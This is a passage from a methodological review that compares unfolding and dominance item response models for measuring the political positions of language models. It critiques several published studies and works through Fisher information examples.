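Accuracy is an insensitive way to score the predictions. If a language model agrees with a statement, predicted probabilities of agreement of 0.88 and 0.60 both count as correct. The logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer distinguishes them, with scores of −0.13 and −0.51. A difference in accuracy also has to be large to be convincing. In the immigration survey, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's two models differed by two percentage points, which would be about 40 answers out of 1,978.

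Related language models make this test too easy, because the answers of one version of Claude help to estimate the curves that predict another version's hidden answers. A harder test would leave a whole family of models out when estimating the curves, then use half of each member's answers to find its position and predict the other half.

### Interpersonal values in students

The closest evidence on value items comes from human respondents. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2016) compared the GGUM with the GPCM on answers from 1,893 college students in *Examining the Process of Responding to Circumplex Scales of Interpersonal Values Items*. The questionnaire has eight scales of eight items each. Students rate how important experiences are to them, such as "I feel connected to them" and "I keep my guard up."

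The average adjusted chi-square ratio was 2.35 for the GGUM and 6.37 for the GPCM. This comparison needs some caution because the statistic tended to favor the GGUM in Guan's simulations, but the gap is large. It is similar to the gaps in Guan's data simulated from the GGUM, where the averages for single items, pairs and triples were about 1.5 to 1.7 for the GGUM and 4.9 to 8.6 for the dominance model.

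The AIC values are harder to believe. They averaged 13,952 for the GGUM and 38,779 for the GPCM. With about 15,000 answers per scale, these values imply that the GGUM gave the students' actual answers a typical probability of about 0.63, against 0.28 for the GPCM. That would be a surprisingly large improvement on a five-point scale. The gap between the AIC and BIC also implies 40 parameters for the GPCM, as expected, but about 113 for the GGUM, which should have 48. Ling and colleagues used a different program for each model, and the programs' AICs are probably not comparable.

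Ling and colleagues found that 61 of the 64 items had curves that peaked and fell. But for 43 of these, the peak was between two and four standard deviations from the average student. If the students' positions were normally distributed, only about 43 students would be more than two standard deviations above the average, and two or three would be more than three above. The case for unfolding is much stronger for the 18 items that peaked closer to the average.

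### A more flexible unfolding model

The immigration survey is a better test because its statements are deliberately moderate. Lei and Rodriguez reanalyzed it after finding that the original code had swapped two answer categories. They compared the graded response model and the GGUM with their own ordinal probit unfolding model.

The ordinal probit unfolding model extends their model of votes to several ordered answers. For a moderate statement with five answers, "strongly agree" has one position on the scale and each of the other answers has two, one on either side. A respondent's utility for each of these nine positions is

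utility = −(θ − position)² + normally distributed noise

and the respondent gives the answer whose position has the highest utility. The positions don't have to be symmetric, which is what allows lopsided curves.

| Model | WAIC | Pairs of statements whose correlation the model reproduced (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Graded response | 77,064 | 24 |
| GGUM | 69,431 | 24 |
| Ordinal probit unfolding | 68,591 | 29 |

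The last column comes from simulating answers with each model and checking whether the real rank correlation between two statements fell within the middle 95% of simulated values. For all three models, many of the real correlations fell outside that range. The GGUM's advantage in WAIC over the graded response model, averaged over about 26,000 answers, means it made a typical answer about 16% more probable. The ordinal probit unfolding model added less than 2% to that.

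The graded response model did so badly that something besides two-sided disagreement may be involved. Its ranking of respondents seemed unrelated to their party, and its curve for requiring all undocumented immigrants to leave rose slightly where it should have fallen. In Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's analysis, by contrast, the positions it estimated had closely matched the GGUM's. The swapped categories might explain the conflict. Another possibility is that the model ranked people by their taste for compromise, since most of the ten statements were meant to draw disagreement from both ends. Until someone resolves this, the 16% is a doubtful guide to how much an unfolding model would improve on a dominance model elsewhere.

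The comparison between the two unfolding models is more convincing, because both ranked respondents similarly and separated the parties. One statement offered undocumented immigrants a way to stay if they learned English and paid a large fine. The GGUM's symmetric curve implied that both extremes disagreed about equally. Under the ordinal probit unfolding model, extreme Democrats disagreed much less strongly than extreme Republicans, which seems more plausible. Asymmetric curves also help to show which side a respondent is on. The distribution of a respondent's estimated position had more than one peak for only 8.1% of respondents under this model, compared with 61% under the GGUM.

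The extra flexibility requires more parameters. In the form that Lei and Rodriguez fitted, a statement with five possible answers has 16 parameters, compared with six in the GGUM. A statement with two possible answers has four instead of three, for a total of 184 across the 46 statements in the example. With data from 43 language models, the GGUM is probably the more sensible first choice, and the plots can show whether its assumption of symmetry is badly wrong.

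### Whether better fit changes scores or validity

The 2010 article by Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark drew several replies, including one by Steven Reise and another by Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares. Reise conceded in his title that Thurstone might have been right about attitudes, but said that Drasgow and his colleagues had failed to make the case for personality. Value items ask about attitudes more than habits, so his objection applies less to them. For both value and personality items, there is still the practical question of whether the better-fitting model gives better scores.

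The choice of model can change the order of respondents a great deal at one end of a scale. Ling and colleagues compared students' GGUM positions with their total scores, found by adding up their answers. Across all students, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 on the eight scales. Among the 100 students with the highest GGUM positions, the correlation was 0.81 on the scale for valuing closeness to others, but 0.03 on the scale for valuing submissiveness. All eight items on the submissiveness scale had peaks near the middle, so students beyond those peaks got lower total scores.

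Ling and colleagues correlated both kinds of score with measures of the students' personality and motives, and found no statistically significant differences between the two. For a measure of dominance, the correlations were 0.31 with GGUM scores and 0.27 with added-up scores. For a measure of nurturance, they were 0.53 and 0.51. The personality comparisons used fewer than 80 students, though, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. The much larger immigration survey also showed very little difference in how well the two kinds of score predicted other measures.

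Correlations with another measure may be a poor way to compare the models, because they depend mostly on the many respondents in the middle. Guan describes work by Nathan Carter and colleagues on whether very conscientious people do worse at their jobs than moderately conscientious ones. In two studies, GGUM scores always showed this curved relationship, while scores from a dominance model gave mixed results. In simulations, the same group found that dominance scores are worse at detecting curves when items are closer to the middle of the scale. But Guan reports that GGUM scores can create false curves when the answers follow a dominance model.

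The choice between an unfolding and a dominance model therefore matters least when the tester only needs a rough ranking of language models. It matters more when the tester wants to identify the most extreme language models, or to find out whether moderate ones behave differently from those at both ends, for example by refusing more often.

### One curved dimension or two straight ones

A dominance model with two dimensions can look like an unfolding model with one. Suppose the log-odds of agreeing fall with the square of the distance between the respondent and the statement. Then

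log-odds of agreeing = c − k(θ − δ)² = (c − kδ²) + 2kδθ − kθ²

The right-hand side is a constant plus a multiple of θ and a multiple of θ². If we treat θ and θ² as two separate traits, this is a two-dimensional dominance model that gives exactly the same probabilities. The second "trait" is how far a respondent is from the middle. GGUM curves aren't exactly quadratic, but they are close to quadratic near the peak.

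Psychologists have known about this problem since at least the 1970s. Guan cites simulations by Louis Tay and Fritz Drasgow of answers to questions about emotions, such as happiness and sadness, that followed an unfolding model. Principal component analysis, which summarizes answers with a few weighted sums and so assumes straight-line relationships, produced a spurious extra dimension. A tester who analyzes answers about taxes this way might report that language models differ in both "support for taxation" and "moderation", when they differ only in the first.

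A two-dimensional 2PL has two slopes and a constant for each statement, which gives it three parameters per statement, the same as the GGUM. It also needs a second position for each language model. Counting parameters isn't enough to choose between the two. Lei and Rodriguez note that adding dimensions often fails to fix a dominance model's poor fit and makes the results harder to interpret. But the two-dimensional model sometimes fits as well as the GGUM, as it did in the roll-call results for the 116th House.

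A plot of the two estimated dimensions is more informative. If there is only one unfolding dimension, respondents at θ = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 will have coordinates of (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which lie on a U-shaped curve. The program may rotate or flip the U. Two unrelated traits would give a scattered cloud. The plot can't rule out a real second trait that is strongest at both ends of the scale, such as a dislike of compromise, so the tester should also look at the language models' stated reasons.

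### Models with a distance term

A third kind of model combines a general tendency with distance. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, fitted one to results from 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The latent space item response model places every language model and every question on a map:

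log-odds of a correct answer = θ + β − distance between the language model and the question

Here θ is the language model's overall performance and β is the easiness of the question. The item response model placed language models and questions on a two-dimensional map, and a language model did better on questions near it than expected from its overall performance.

These questions have right answers, but the formula could also describe agreement with value statements. θ would then be a language model's general readiness to agree, β would be the statement's general appeal, and the map would represent views. On a one-dimensional map, the curve is very close to a GGUM with α = 1 and a threshold τ of −(θ + β). The two curves are equal at the peak, and their log-odds never differ by more than 0.29. The important difference is that θ allows some language models to agree with statements farther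 from their own position than others would, while the GGUM gives every language model the same threshold for a given statement.

The map can reflect things other than content. In one task, which asks whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, Luo and colleagues found two separate groups of questions. The correct answer was "No" for all 145 questions in one group and "Yes" for all 105 in the other. They added a term for each language model's tendency to do better or worse when a particular answer is correct. For two language models whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers, leaving this term out of the scores moved their ranks by hundreds of places in opposite directions. In a questionnaire that puts each statement in several wordings, a similar term for the wording could help keep a bias toward "yes" or "no" from affecting the estimated views.

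For 43 language models and 46 statements, counting the language models' positions, a one-dimensional map requires 178 estimates, the GGUM 181, and a two-dimensional map 267. Because the one-dimensional map requires about as many estimates as the GGUM, it is a reasonable third candidate when predicting hidden answers. If it predicted them better than the GGUM, the most likely reason would be that some language models agree more readily than others, whatever the statement.

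## What response models fitted to language models have shown

Researchers have placed language models on political scales using item response models, methods for scaling votes, and weighted sums of answers. None of these studies appears to have tested whether support for an item only rises or only falls along the scale, or to have compared the GGUM with the 2PL. The results therefore show where language models fall on these scales if a dominance model, or something close to one, is right.

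### Legislators, judges and voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering 43 language models in its August 2026 version. The researchers gave the language models bills, court cases and survey questions on which people had already taken a position, so that people and language models could be placed on the same scale. They told each language model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, a Supreme Court judge or a voter.

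| | Bills | Court cases | Survey questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | 1,749 Supreme Court cases, 2006–2026 | 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study |
| People | 1,327 members of Congress | 16 justices | 60,000 respondents |
| Language models | 42 | 40 | 41 |
| Method | W-NOMINATE in two dimensions | One-dimensional Bayesian item response model | Principal component analysis, plus a 2PL |
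| Where the language models land | Mostly between the parties on the main dimension, liberal on civil rights | All to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy | All on the Democratic side |

On the survey scale, strong Republicans average about +4.2 and strong Democrats about −3. The most liberal language models, including GPT-4o and GLM 5 Turbo, are well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative ones, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, are slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

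The three scales differ in how much the language models' answers shape them. In the survey, voters outnumber language models by more than 1,400 to one, so the principal component describes how voters' answers vary. The court data contain 40 language models and only 16 justices, none of whom voted on every case. Aldahoul and colleagues used Justices Scalia and Ginsburg to fix the direction of that scale, but the estimated discrimination of each case may still depend heavily on how the language models differ from one another.

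Some language models also rank differently on different scales. GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative on bills and among the most liberal on the survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE is the reverse. GLM 5 Turbo may, like the Squad, reject bills because they don't go far enough. One could check this by seeing whether it votes nay on the same bills as the most liberal Democrats. But two-sided opposition wouldn't explain Phi 3.5 MoE. Aldahoul and colleagues explain scattered votes more simply, by suggesting that the text of a bill or case rarely makes it obvious which side is liberal and which is conservative.

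At least one language model's position on the bills scale probably has little to do with politics. Llama 3.2 1B appears among the most liberal language models on that scale, but when Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the order of "yay", "nay" and "abstain" on bills from one Congress, its answers agreed with one another no better than chance. A simpler measure in their supplement, which counts how often each language model votes with members of each party, puts Llama 3.2 among the most Republican-leaning.

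The role given in the prompt also affects how models answer. Thirty-three language models usually took a side even without the instruction to pretend to be a voter, and their answers with and without it were fairly similar, with an average agreement of about 0.7 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GLM 5 Turbo took no side on any survey question without the instruction, so its position on the survey scale describes how it portrays a voter.

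### Offsetting views and centrist views

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the language models look moderate mostly because their strong views cancel out, not because they hold moderate views on everything. For instance, Mistral Large is liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

Judging by their own figures, this seems only partly right. Across all pairs of language model and survey topic, about half of the positions are more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, but only about 3% are more conservative than the average strong Republican's. So models that are strongly liberal on some topics usually fall between the two parties on others, and are much less often strongly conservative on them.

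To measure inconsistency, Aldahoul and colleagues code each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculate the variance of a respondent's 46 answers. The average variance is 0.60 for language models and 0.61 for strong partisans, compared with 0.79 for the median voter. They conclude that language models are about as consistent as strongly partisan voters.

However, every answer is either +1 or −1, so its square is always 1, and

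variance = 1 − (average answer)²

The variance therefore contains no information beyond the average. A variance of 0.60 means that eight or nine of the 46 answers go against the respondent's usual side, and 0.79 means that twelve or thirteen do. Anyone whose answers split evenly has a variance of 1, whether they are a committed centrist or hold extreme views that cancel out. Language models have a lower variance than the median voter, which means only that their answers lean further to one side.

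Aldahoul and colleagues compared three language models before and after instruction tuning. The untuned versions scored near the political center and had a variance at or above the median voter's, while the tuned versions scored close to strong Democrats and had a lower variance. The researchers suggest that tuning makes the models' views more coherent as well as more liberal. Here too, the move to the left would lower the variance by itself, so the lower variance isn't separate evidence of coherence.

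Their second measure of inconsistency uses the 2PL, and it has the same limitation. Let x be 1 if a respondent agrees with an item and 0 if they disagree. Once we know the items' slopes and difficulties, the probability of a whole set of answers depends on θ only through

exp(θ × sum of a·x) / product of [1 + exp(a(θ − b))]

The denominator is the same for everyone who answered the same items. Two of these respondents with the same weighted sum of answers therefore get the same estimated θ and the same standard error, whichever items they agreed with. Aldahoul and colleagues measure inconsistency as 1 divided by the standard error, so higher values mean more inconsistent answers. The measure is about 4.5 for strong partisans and 5.6 for the median voter. They acknowledge that the test is most informative in the middle of the scale. The measure therefore mainly shows how close a respondent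 is to the middle.

Here is an example with two topics, taxes and policing. One respondent is far to the left on taxes and far to the right on policing, and the other is a centrist on both:

| Statement | Offsetting views | Centrist |
|---|---|---|
| "Taxes should double" | agree | disagree |
| "Taxes should be abolished" | disagree | disagree |
| "Police budgets should double" | agree | disagree |
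| "Police budgets should be abolished" | disagree | disagree |
| "Taxes should stay about where they are" | disagree | agree |
| "Police budgets should stay about where they are" | disagree | agree |

Suppose θ runs from left to right and the four extreme statements follow a 2PL. The two left-wing statements have a = −2 and b = −1, and the two right-wing ones have a = 2 and b = 1. The respondent with offsetting views agrees with one statement on each side, so their responses, weighted by a, sum to −2 + 2 = 0. The centrist agrees with none of the four and also gets 0, so the 2PL gives both respondents the same position.

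Under the 2PL, the centrist's four answers are about 55 times as probable as the other respondent's at every position on the scale, so this difference doesn't affect θ. A person-fit statistic, which measures how probable a respondent's whole pattern of answers is, might therefore flag the offsetting views as unusual, but none of the positions or variances that Aldahoul and colleagues report would.

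The centrist agrees with both intermediate statements and the other respondent rejects both, so these statements separate the two directly. A one-dimensional GGUM still can't describe the offsetting views properly. If both statements have the worked item's parameters (α = 2, δ = 0 and τ = −1) and positions in the population follow a standard normal distribution, the estimated distribution for the position of the respondent with offsetting views has two peaks, near −1 and 1. Each peak is nearly four times as probable as 0. The distribution's average is 0, the same as the centrist's, so comparing only average positions would miss the difference. A separate scale for each topic would correctly place the respondent at opposite ends of the two scales.

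Letting answers be neutral also helps. Aldahoul and colleagues gave several language models real political questions from users' conversations with ChatGPT, and had three other language models classify the replies as conservative, neutral or liberal. Two sets of replies had almost the same overall lean:

| Replies from | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
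| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (the original replies) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 points |

If we code the three categories as 1, 0 and −1, the variance is 0.19 for the GPT replies and 0.33 for Grok's. This variance adds information to the average, because a neutral reply no longer has to count for one side. However, the classifications are rough, since average agreement between pairs of judges was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance.

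Aldahoul and colleagues coded each vote on a bill or court case by whether it matched most Republicans or most Democrats. The median variance for language models was 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on cases. These variances correspond to splits of about 79% to 21% on bills and 55% to 45% on cases, so only the court votes are close to even, although Aldahoul and colleagues describe the votes as split about evenly between the parties. A language model that couldn't identify the conservative side would also produce an even split, so a central position on the court scale is weak evidence of moderate views.

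### A separate curve for refusals

Language models can also look moderate because they decline to answer. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) accounted for this by fitting a 2PL to whether a language model refused and a GPCM to the answers it gave. This is a version of the item response tree, with one trait for avoiding questions and another for ideology.

They fine-tuned two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, toward the left and toward the right. With the untuned versions, that made six models, and they ran each one 105 times on a set of 105 items. Refusals varied enormously:

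| Language model | Tuned left | Untuned | Tuned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.42% | 92.55% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.54% | 55.02% | 12.56% |

Wachter and colleagues conclude that untuned language models often avoid political questions, which casts doubt on earlier claims that the models are partisan. The doubt is well founded for ChatGPT 3.5, which refused 92.55% of the questions and so gave about eight answers per run.

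If we place the untuned versions between the left-tuned and right-tuned ones, refusal peaks in the middle of the political scale. We infer this from the table; Wachter and colleagues do not claim it. Refusal would then unfold along the left-right scale, as if it were a moderate position.

But fine-tuning itself may have removed refusals, because training a language model to give left-wing or right-wing answers also trains it to answer. Refusals could then fall in both directions even if refusing has nothing to do with ideology. A third tuned version, trained on moderate answers in the same format, would help separate these explanations. The peak in refusals would be an effect of training if this version rarely refused, but would be more likely to reflect political position if it refused as often as the untuned version.

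Refusal also varies for reasons unrelated to a language model's position on a left-right scale. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which Google's chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Changing the language is unlikely to have moved Bard from one end of a political scale to the middle, which is a good reason to model avoidance as a separate trait, as Wachter and colleagues do.

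The separate trait also keeps refusals out of the ideology score. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) treats refusals as missing answers in its main analysis but also reports results with every refusal scored at the midpoint, on the argument that a user who reads a reply giving both sides comes away with a middle position. Midpoint scoring may be reasonable for studying the effect on users, but it can place a language model that refuses often near the middle regardless of its other answers. A language model that refuses 92.55% of items and gives the most left-wing answer to the rest would average −0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

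Before fitting the GPCM to the remaining answers, Wachter and colleagues reversed the scores of left-leaning items so that all items were scored in the same political direction. Their inventory includes some intermediate statements, for example on abortion, for which neither direction of scoring is right. The 630 runs come from only six models, so they wouldn't be enough to show whether agreement with those statements peaks at an intermediate position.

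### Parliamentary motions

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) used real motions instead of survey questions in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament with the votes of 15 parties, 10,584 from the Norwegian parliament with the votes of 9, and 2,480 from the Spanish parliament with the votes of 10. They asked language models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, to vote for or against each motion. For Spain, the models could also abstain.

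Chen and colleagues used partial least squares regression rather than an item response model. Experts had already rated most of the parties on two scales, one for economic policy and one running from green and libertarian values to traditional and authoritarian ones. Chen and colleagues found a weighted sum of votes that reproduced these ratings, then applied the same weights to the language models' votes. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from the others, the predictions accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the ratings. This supports the method for parties, but it doesn't show that support for each motion only rises or only falls along a scale.

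The language models' positions were center-left in all three countries. Their answers agreed most with those of left-wing and green parties and least with those of the far right. In the Netherlands, however, they scored about 5 to 6 on the traditional-values scale, while the progressive parties GroenLinks-PvdA, the Party for the Animals, Volt and D66 scored about 1 to 2.

A weighted sum can produce such a gap when votes are very noisy. Suppose every motion counts equally, and a party that always takes the progressive side scores 1 while one that never does scores 9. A language model that takes the progressive side on 60% of motions then scores 4.2. That score could come from a moderate model that supports the milder progressive motions, or from a progressive model that misinterprets many motions. Chen and colleagues found that smaller language models sometimes changed their votes when the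 prompt was reworded, so noise is a plausible explanation for their scores. It is less plausible for the two GPT models, whose votes were highly stable.

In the Spanish results, the language models' positions formed a nearly straight diagonal line across the two scales, which may also reflect something other than ideology. A weighted sum would produce such a line if the models differed mainly in one respect. That could be ideology, with economic and social views moving together, or it could be readiness to vote "for". Comparing each model's position with the number of motions it supported would help distinguish these explanations.

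If a motion fails, the existing law stays in force, as it does when a bill fails, and this favors a dominance curve. But Chen and colleagues gave the language models only the part of a motion that proposes action, without saying what would happen if the motion failed. A language model could therefore respond as it would to a bare statement and reject a moderate motion because it doesn't go far enough.

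### The Political Compass as a weighted sum

Many studies of language models use the Political Compass, whose scoring method is secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the method by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and recording the scores. They fitted weights to 322 of the sets and predicted the scores of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

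The score on each axis is a sum in which each answer to each proposition adds a fixed number of points. Eighteen of the 62 propositions affect the economic score and 43 affect the social score. Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for each economic proposition, and the social score by an average of 0.47 points for each social proposition. Over all the propositions on an axis, these changes add up to about 20 points, the full length of the axis.

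Every scored proposition puts two of its four answers on one side of the axis and two on the other. Disagreement with a proposition therefore always counts in the same direction, whatever the reason for it, so the scoring mishandles intermediate statements just as Likert's summed ratings do.

The one proposition that affects neither score states that a genuine free market requires restrictions on multinationals' ability to create monopolies. A socialist might reject it because they don't want a free market, and a libertarian might reject it because they don't want restrictions. Nobody outside the website knows why the proposition has no weight, but a weighted sum of this kind can't use an item that people reject from both sides.

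Debevc and colleagues also show that answers unrelated to the propositions can produce a score at the center. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 300 combinations of language, wording and format, and varied the order and labels of the options. A language model that guesses at random or always picks the first option scores (0, 0) when its scores are averaged over those variations. Without the variations, always picking the first option, "strongly disagree", gives a score of 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the authoritarian side of the social axis.

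To find out what lies behind a central score, they calculated two further measures. Extremeness is the share of propositions for which a language model's most probable answer is "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Directional agreement is the share of answers that point in a chosen direction. For language models with no assigned position or a centrist one, that direction is libertarian-left. Random answers would give 0.50 on both measures. The results for the economic propositions include these:

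| Language model | Extremeness | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no persona | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, no persona | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to be a centrist | 0.21 | 0.64 |

Gemma 3 1B scores near the center because its strong answers point equally in both directions. The propositions' content much more likely had little effect on its answers than that the model holds offsetting political views, because its directional agreement stayed at about 0.50 on both axes whatever persona it had. Offsetting views would produce the same figures, but they should also produce the same answer to a proposition when the format changes.

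The centrist instruction affected Gemma 3 27B differently. It mostly replaced "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", and rarely switched an answer between agreement and disagreement. A questionnaire that recorded only agreement or disagreement would have missed most of the change. Moderate statements would provide a further test, because a language model that had really moved to the center should start agreeing with them, while one that had only softened its answers might not.

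### What each scoring rule assumes

Most of these methods are weighted sums or, like the 2PL and GPCM, estimate θ from one. They differ mainly in where the weights come from:

| Method | Used by | Assumption about each item |
|---|---|---|
| W-NOMINATE | Aldahoul and colleagues, for bills | The respondent chooses between two positions; support can decline past a peak, but only toward one half |
| One-dimensional Bayesian item response model | Aldahoul and colleagues, for court cases | The chance of choosing a given side only rises or only falls with θ |
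| Principal component analysis | Aldahoul and colleagues, for survey questions | Each answer adds a fixed amount, with weights that capture as much variation between respondents as possible |
| 2PL and GPCM | Wachter and colleagues | Refusal rises with avoidance, and the average answer rises with ideology |
| Partial least squares | Chen and colleagues | Each vote adds a fixed amount, with weights that reproduce experts' ratings of parties |
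| Political Compass scoring | Debevc and colleagues | Each answer adds a fixed number of points, set by the test's creators |

*Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT*, a project page for a paper on refusals, describes a Bayesian model that estimates each language model's position in a space of several dimensions, along with the items' discriminations and difficulties. Even with several dimensions, the standard form of such a model still assumes that moving in a straight line through the space can only raise or only lower the chance of agreeing with an item. It can represent agreement that peaks at a middle position only indirectly, if one dimension comes to represent distance from the middle of another.

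The page reports a correlation of 0.98 with the main dimension of DW-NOMINATE, a version of NOMINATE. This is good evidence that the software recovers the usual left-right order, but it can't show that the curves have the right shape, because NOMINATE's own curves hardly bend in most real data.

The page also reports that the results depended on the prior, meaning the assumptions an analyst makes before seeing the data. With a flat prior on how the discriminations correlate, the model recovered the underlying structure with a correlation of about 56%. The correlation was about 40% with a more structured prior and about 10% with a prior that assumed independent discriminations. Anyone using such a model to choose value items should therefore check whether the same items look discriminating under different priors.

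Fitting the GGUM to existing language model data would be difficult because the data lack respondents on the right. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a study that placed 96.3% of language models in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, and all 41 language models in the survey by Aldahoul and colleagues were on the Democratic side. The 60,000 voters in that survey cover both sides, so their answers could show which of the 46 questions have a peaked response curve for people, but not whether the language models' answers follow the same curves.

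## How the model changes which items count as discriminating

A tester who fits an unfolding model and a dominance model to the same answers can reach opposite conclusions about whether to keep an item. The tester can compare the models by calculating the item's Fisher information under each.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely an item's answer locates a respondent at a given position. For items with two possible answers,

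information = (slope of the log-odds)² × P(1 − P)

The slope is how fast the log-odds of agreeing change with θ. P(1 − P) is the variance of the answer, which peaks at 0.25 when agreement and disagreement are equally likely. An answer is therefore uninformative at a position if a small move along the scale wouldn't change the odds of agreeing, or if we could already predict the answer.

If a respondent's answers are independent once we know θ, we can add up the information from all the items. With enough items, the standard error of the estimated position is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A total of 4 gives a standard error of about 0.5.

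Under the 2PL, the slope of the log-odds is *a* at every *θ*, so the information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). The information peaks at *θ* = *b*, where it equals *a*²/4, so doubling *a* quadruples the peak. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to choose benchmark questions.

The GGUM needs one more step. Its log-odds contain two ln cosh terms, and the derivative of ln cosh(u) is tanh(u), a function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at u = 0. With x = θ − δ,

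slope = (α/2) × [tanh(αx/2) − 3 tanh(3αx/2)]

At the statement's location, both tanh terms are 0, so the information is 0 too.

For the worked item, "taxes should stay about where they are" (α = 2, δ = 0, τ = −1), the slope one unit above the statement is 0.762 − 3 × 0.995, or −2.22. The probability of agreement there is 0.53, so the information is 2.22² × 0.53 × 0.47, or about 1.23.

### A peaked item and a rising item

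Compare that item with "taxes should be higher than they are now", and suppose this second statement follows a 2PL with a = 1 and b = 0. The table gives the information from each:

| θ | "Stay about where they are" (GGUM) | "Higher than they are now" (2PL) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

An answer to the peaked item gives about six times as much information as an answer to the rising one when the model is one unit from the middle, and about four times as much when averaged over the five positions.

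Suppose an analyst fits a 2PL to the peaked item, with equal numbers of language models at the five positions. The best-fitting 2PL has to match both the total number of agreements and the sum of θ over the language models that agree. That sum is zero on average, because those at −1 and −2 cancel those at 1 and 2. A flat line at 0.44, the overall agreement rate, matches both. The fitted a is therefore 0, and under the 2PL the item gives no information about any language model's position.

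A simpler analysis leads to the same decision. The correlation between position and agreement is 0 for the peaked item and 0.56 for the rising one. Testers don't know the positions, so they often use the item-total correlation, which is the correlation between the answer to an item and the total score on the others. This is also 0 for the peaked item if the other items cover both ends of the scale equally. A dominance analysis would therefore keep the rising item and drop the peaked one, even though the peaked item is stronger.

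The 0 in the middle of the GGUM column applies only to small differences in position near the flat top of the curve. The item still separates moderate language models from extreme ones very well, since agreement is about seven times as likely at 0 as at −2 or 2. To rank the moderate models against each other, a tester needs rising items, or peaked items located about one unit to either side of them.

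This may explain why, in *Developing Ideal Intermediate Personality Items for the Ideal Point Model*, intermediate items gave more information than extreme items about human respondents with high levels of the trait. Suppose an intermediate item has the same α and τ as the worked item and is located at δ = 1. At θ = 3, agreement with this item falls as θ rises, and the item gives information of 0.44. "Taxes should double" (a = 2, b = 1) gives only 0.07, because nearly everyone at θ = 3 agrees with it.

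### Which side of the peak

The figures for the peaked item apply only if we already know whether the respondent's position is near −1 or near 1. We couldn't determine this even from responses to a hundred statements located at δ = 0, so we also need items located elsewhere.

Rising items can do this, but one is rarely enough. Agreement with "taxes should be higher than they are now" is 2.7 times as likely at θ = 1 as at θ = −1. A tester who asked five such questions and went with the majority answer would put a language model at 1 or −1 on the wrong side about 12% of the time.

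Agreement with an extreme statement, when it happens, is much stronger evidence of which side a language model is on. A model at θ = 1 is about 28 times as likely to agree with "taxes should double" as one at θ = −1, but it agrees only half the time. If "taxes should be abolished" is the mirror image (a = −2, b = −1), about 49% of language models at θ = 1 would reject both statements, as would about 49% of those at θ = −1, so rejecting both gives no evidence about a model's side. The peaked item's high information can be used only in a questionnaire that has enough items of these other kinds.

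### When the language models are all on one side

If the sample contains only language models at −2, −1 and 0, agreement with the peaked item rises from 0.12 to 0.53 to 0.88. A 2PL model fits this well, with a = 1.99 and b = −1.04. The peaked item, which had no discrimination in the full sample, now looks twice as discriminating as the rising item. Its correlation with position is 0.62, compared with 0.34 for the rising item.

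The fitted slope depends on which positions the sample covers:

| Positions in the sample, in equal numbers | Fitted 2PL slope, peaked item | Fitted 2PL slope, rising item |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 0 | 1.99 | 1 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, 0, 1, 2 | −0.68 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.99 | 1 |

*Effects of Respondent Training on Self-Report Personality Assessment* (Zhang, 2018) describes a standard selling point of item response theory, that an item should have the same difficulty and discrimination whoever responds. The last column shows this property, and the middle column shows how it is affected when the item response model has the wrong shape. The statement and the way language models respond to it are the same in every row.

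New releases could change an item's apparent discrimination in the same way. Suppose a tester starts with ten language models at each of −2, −1 and 0, and later adds twenty at each of 1 and 2. The fitted slope would fall from 1.99 to about −0.13. The tester might wrongly conclude that the item no longer discriminated between language models, or that newer ones understood it differently.

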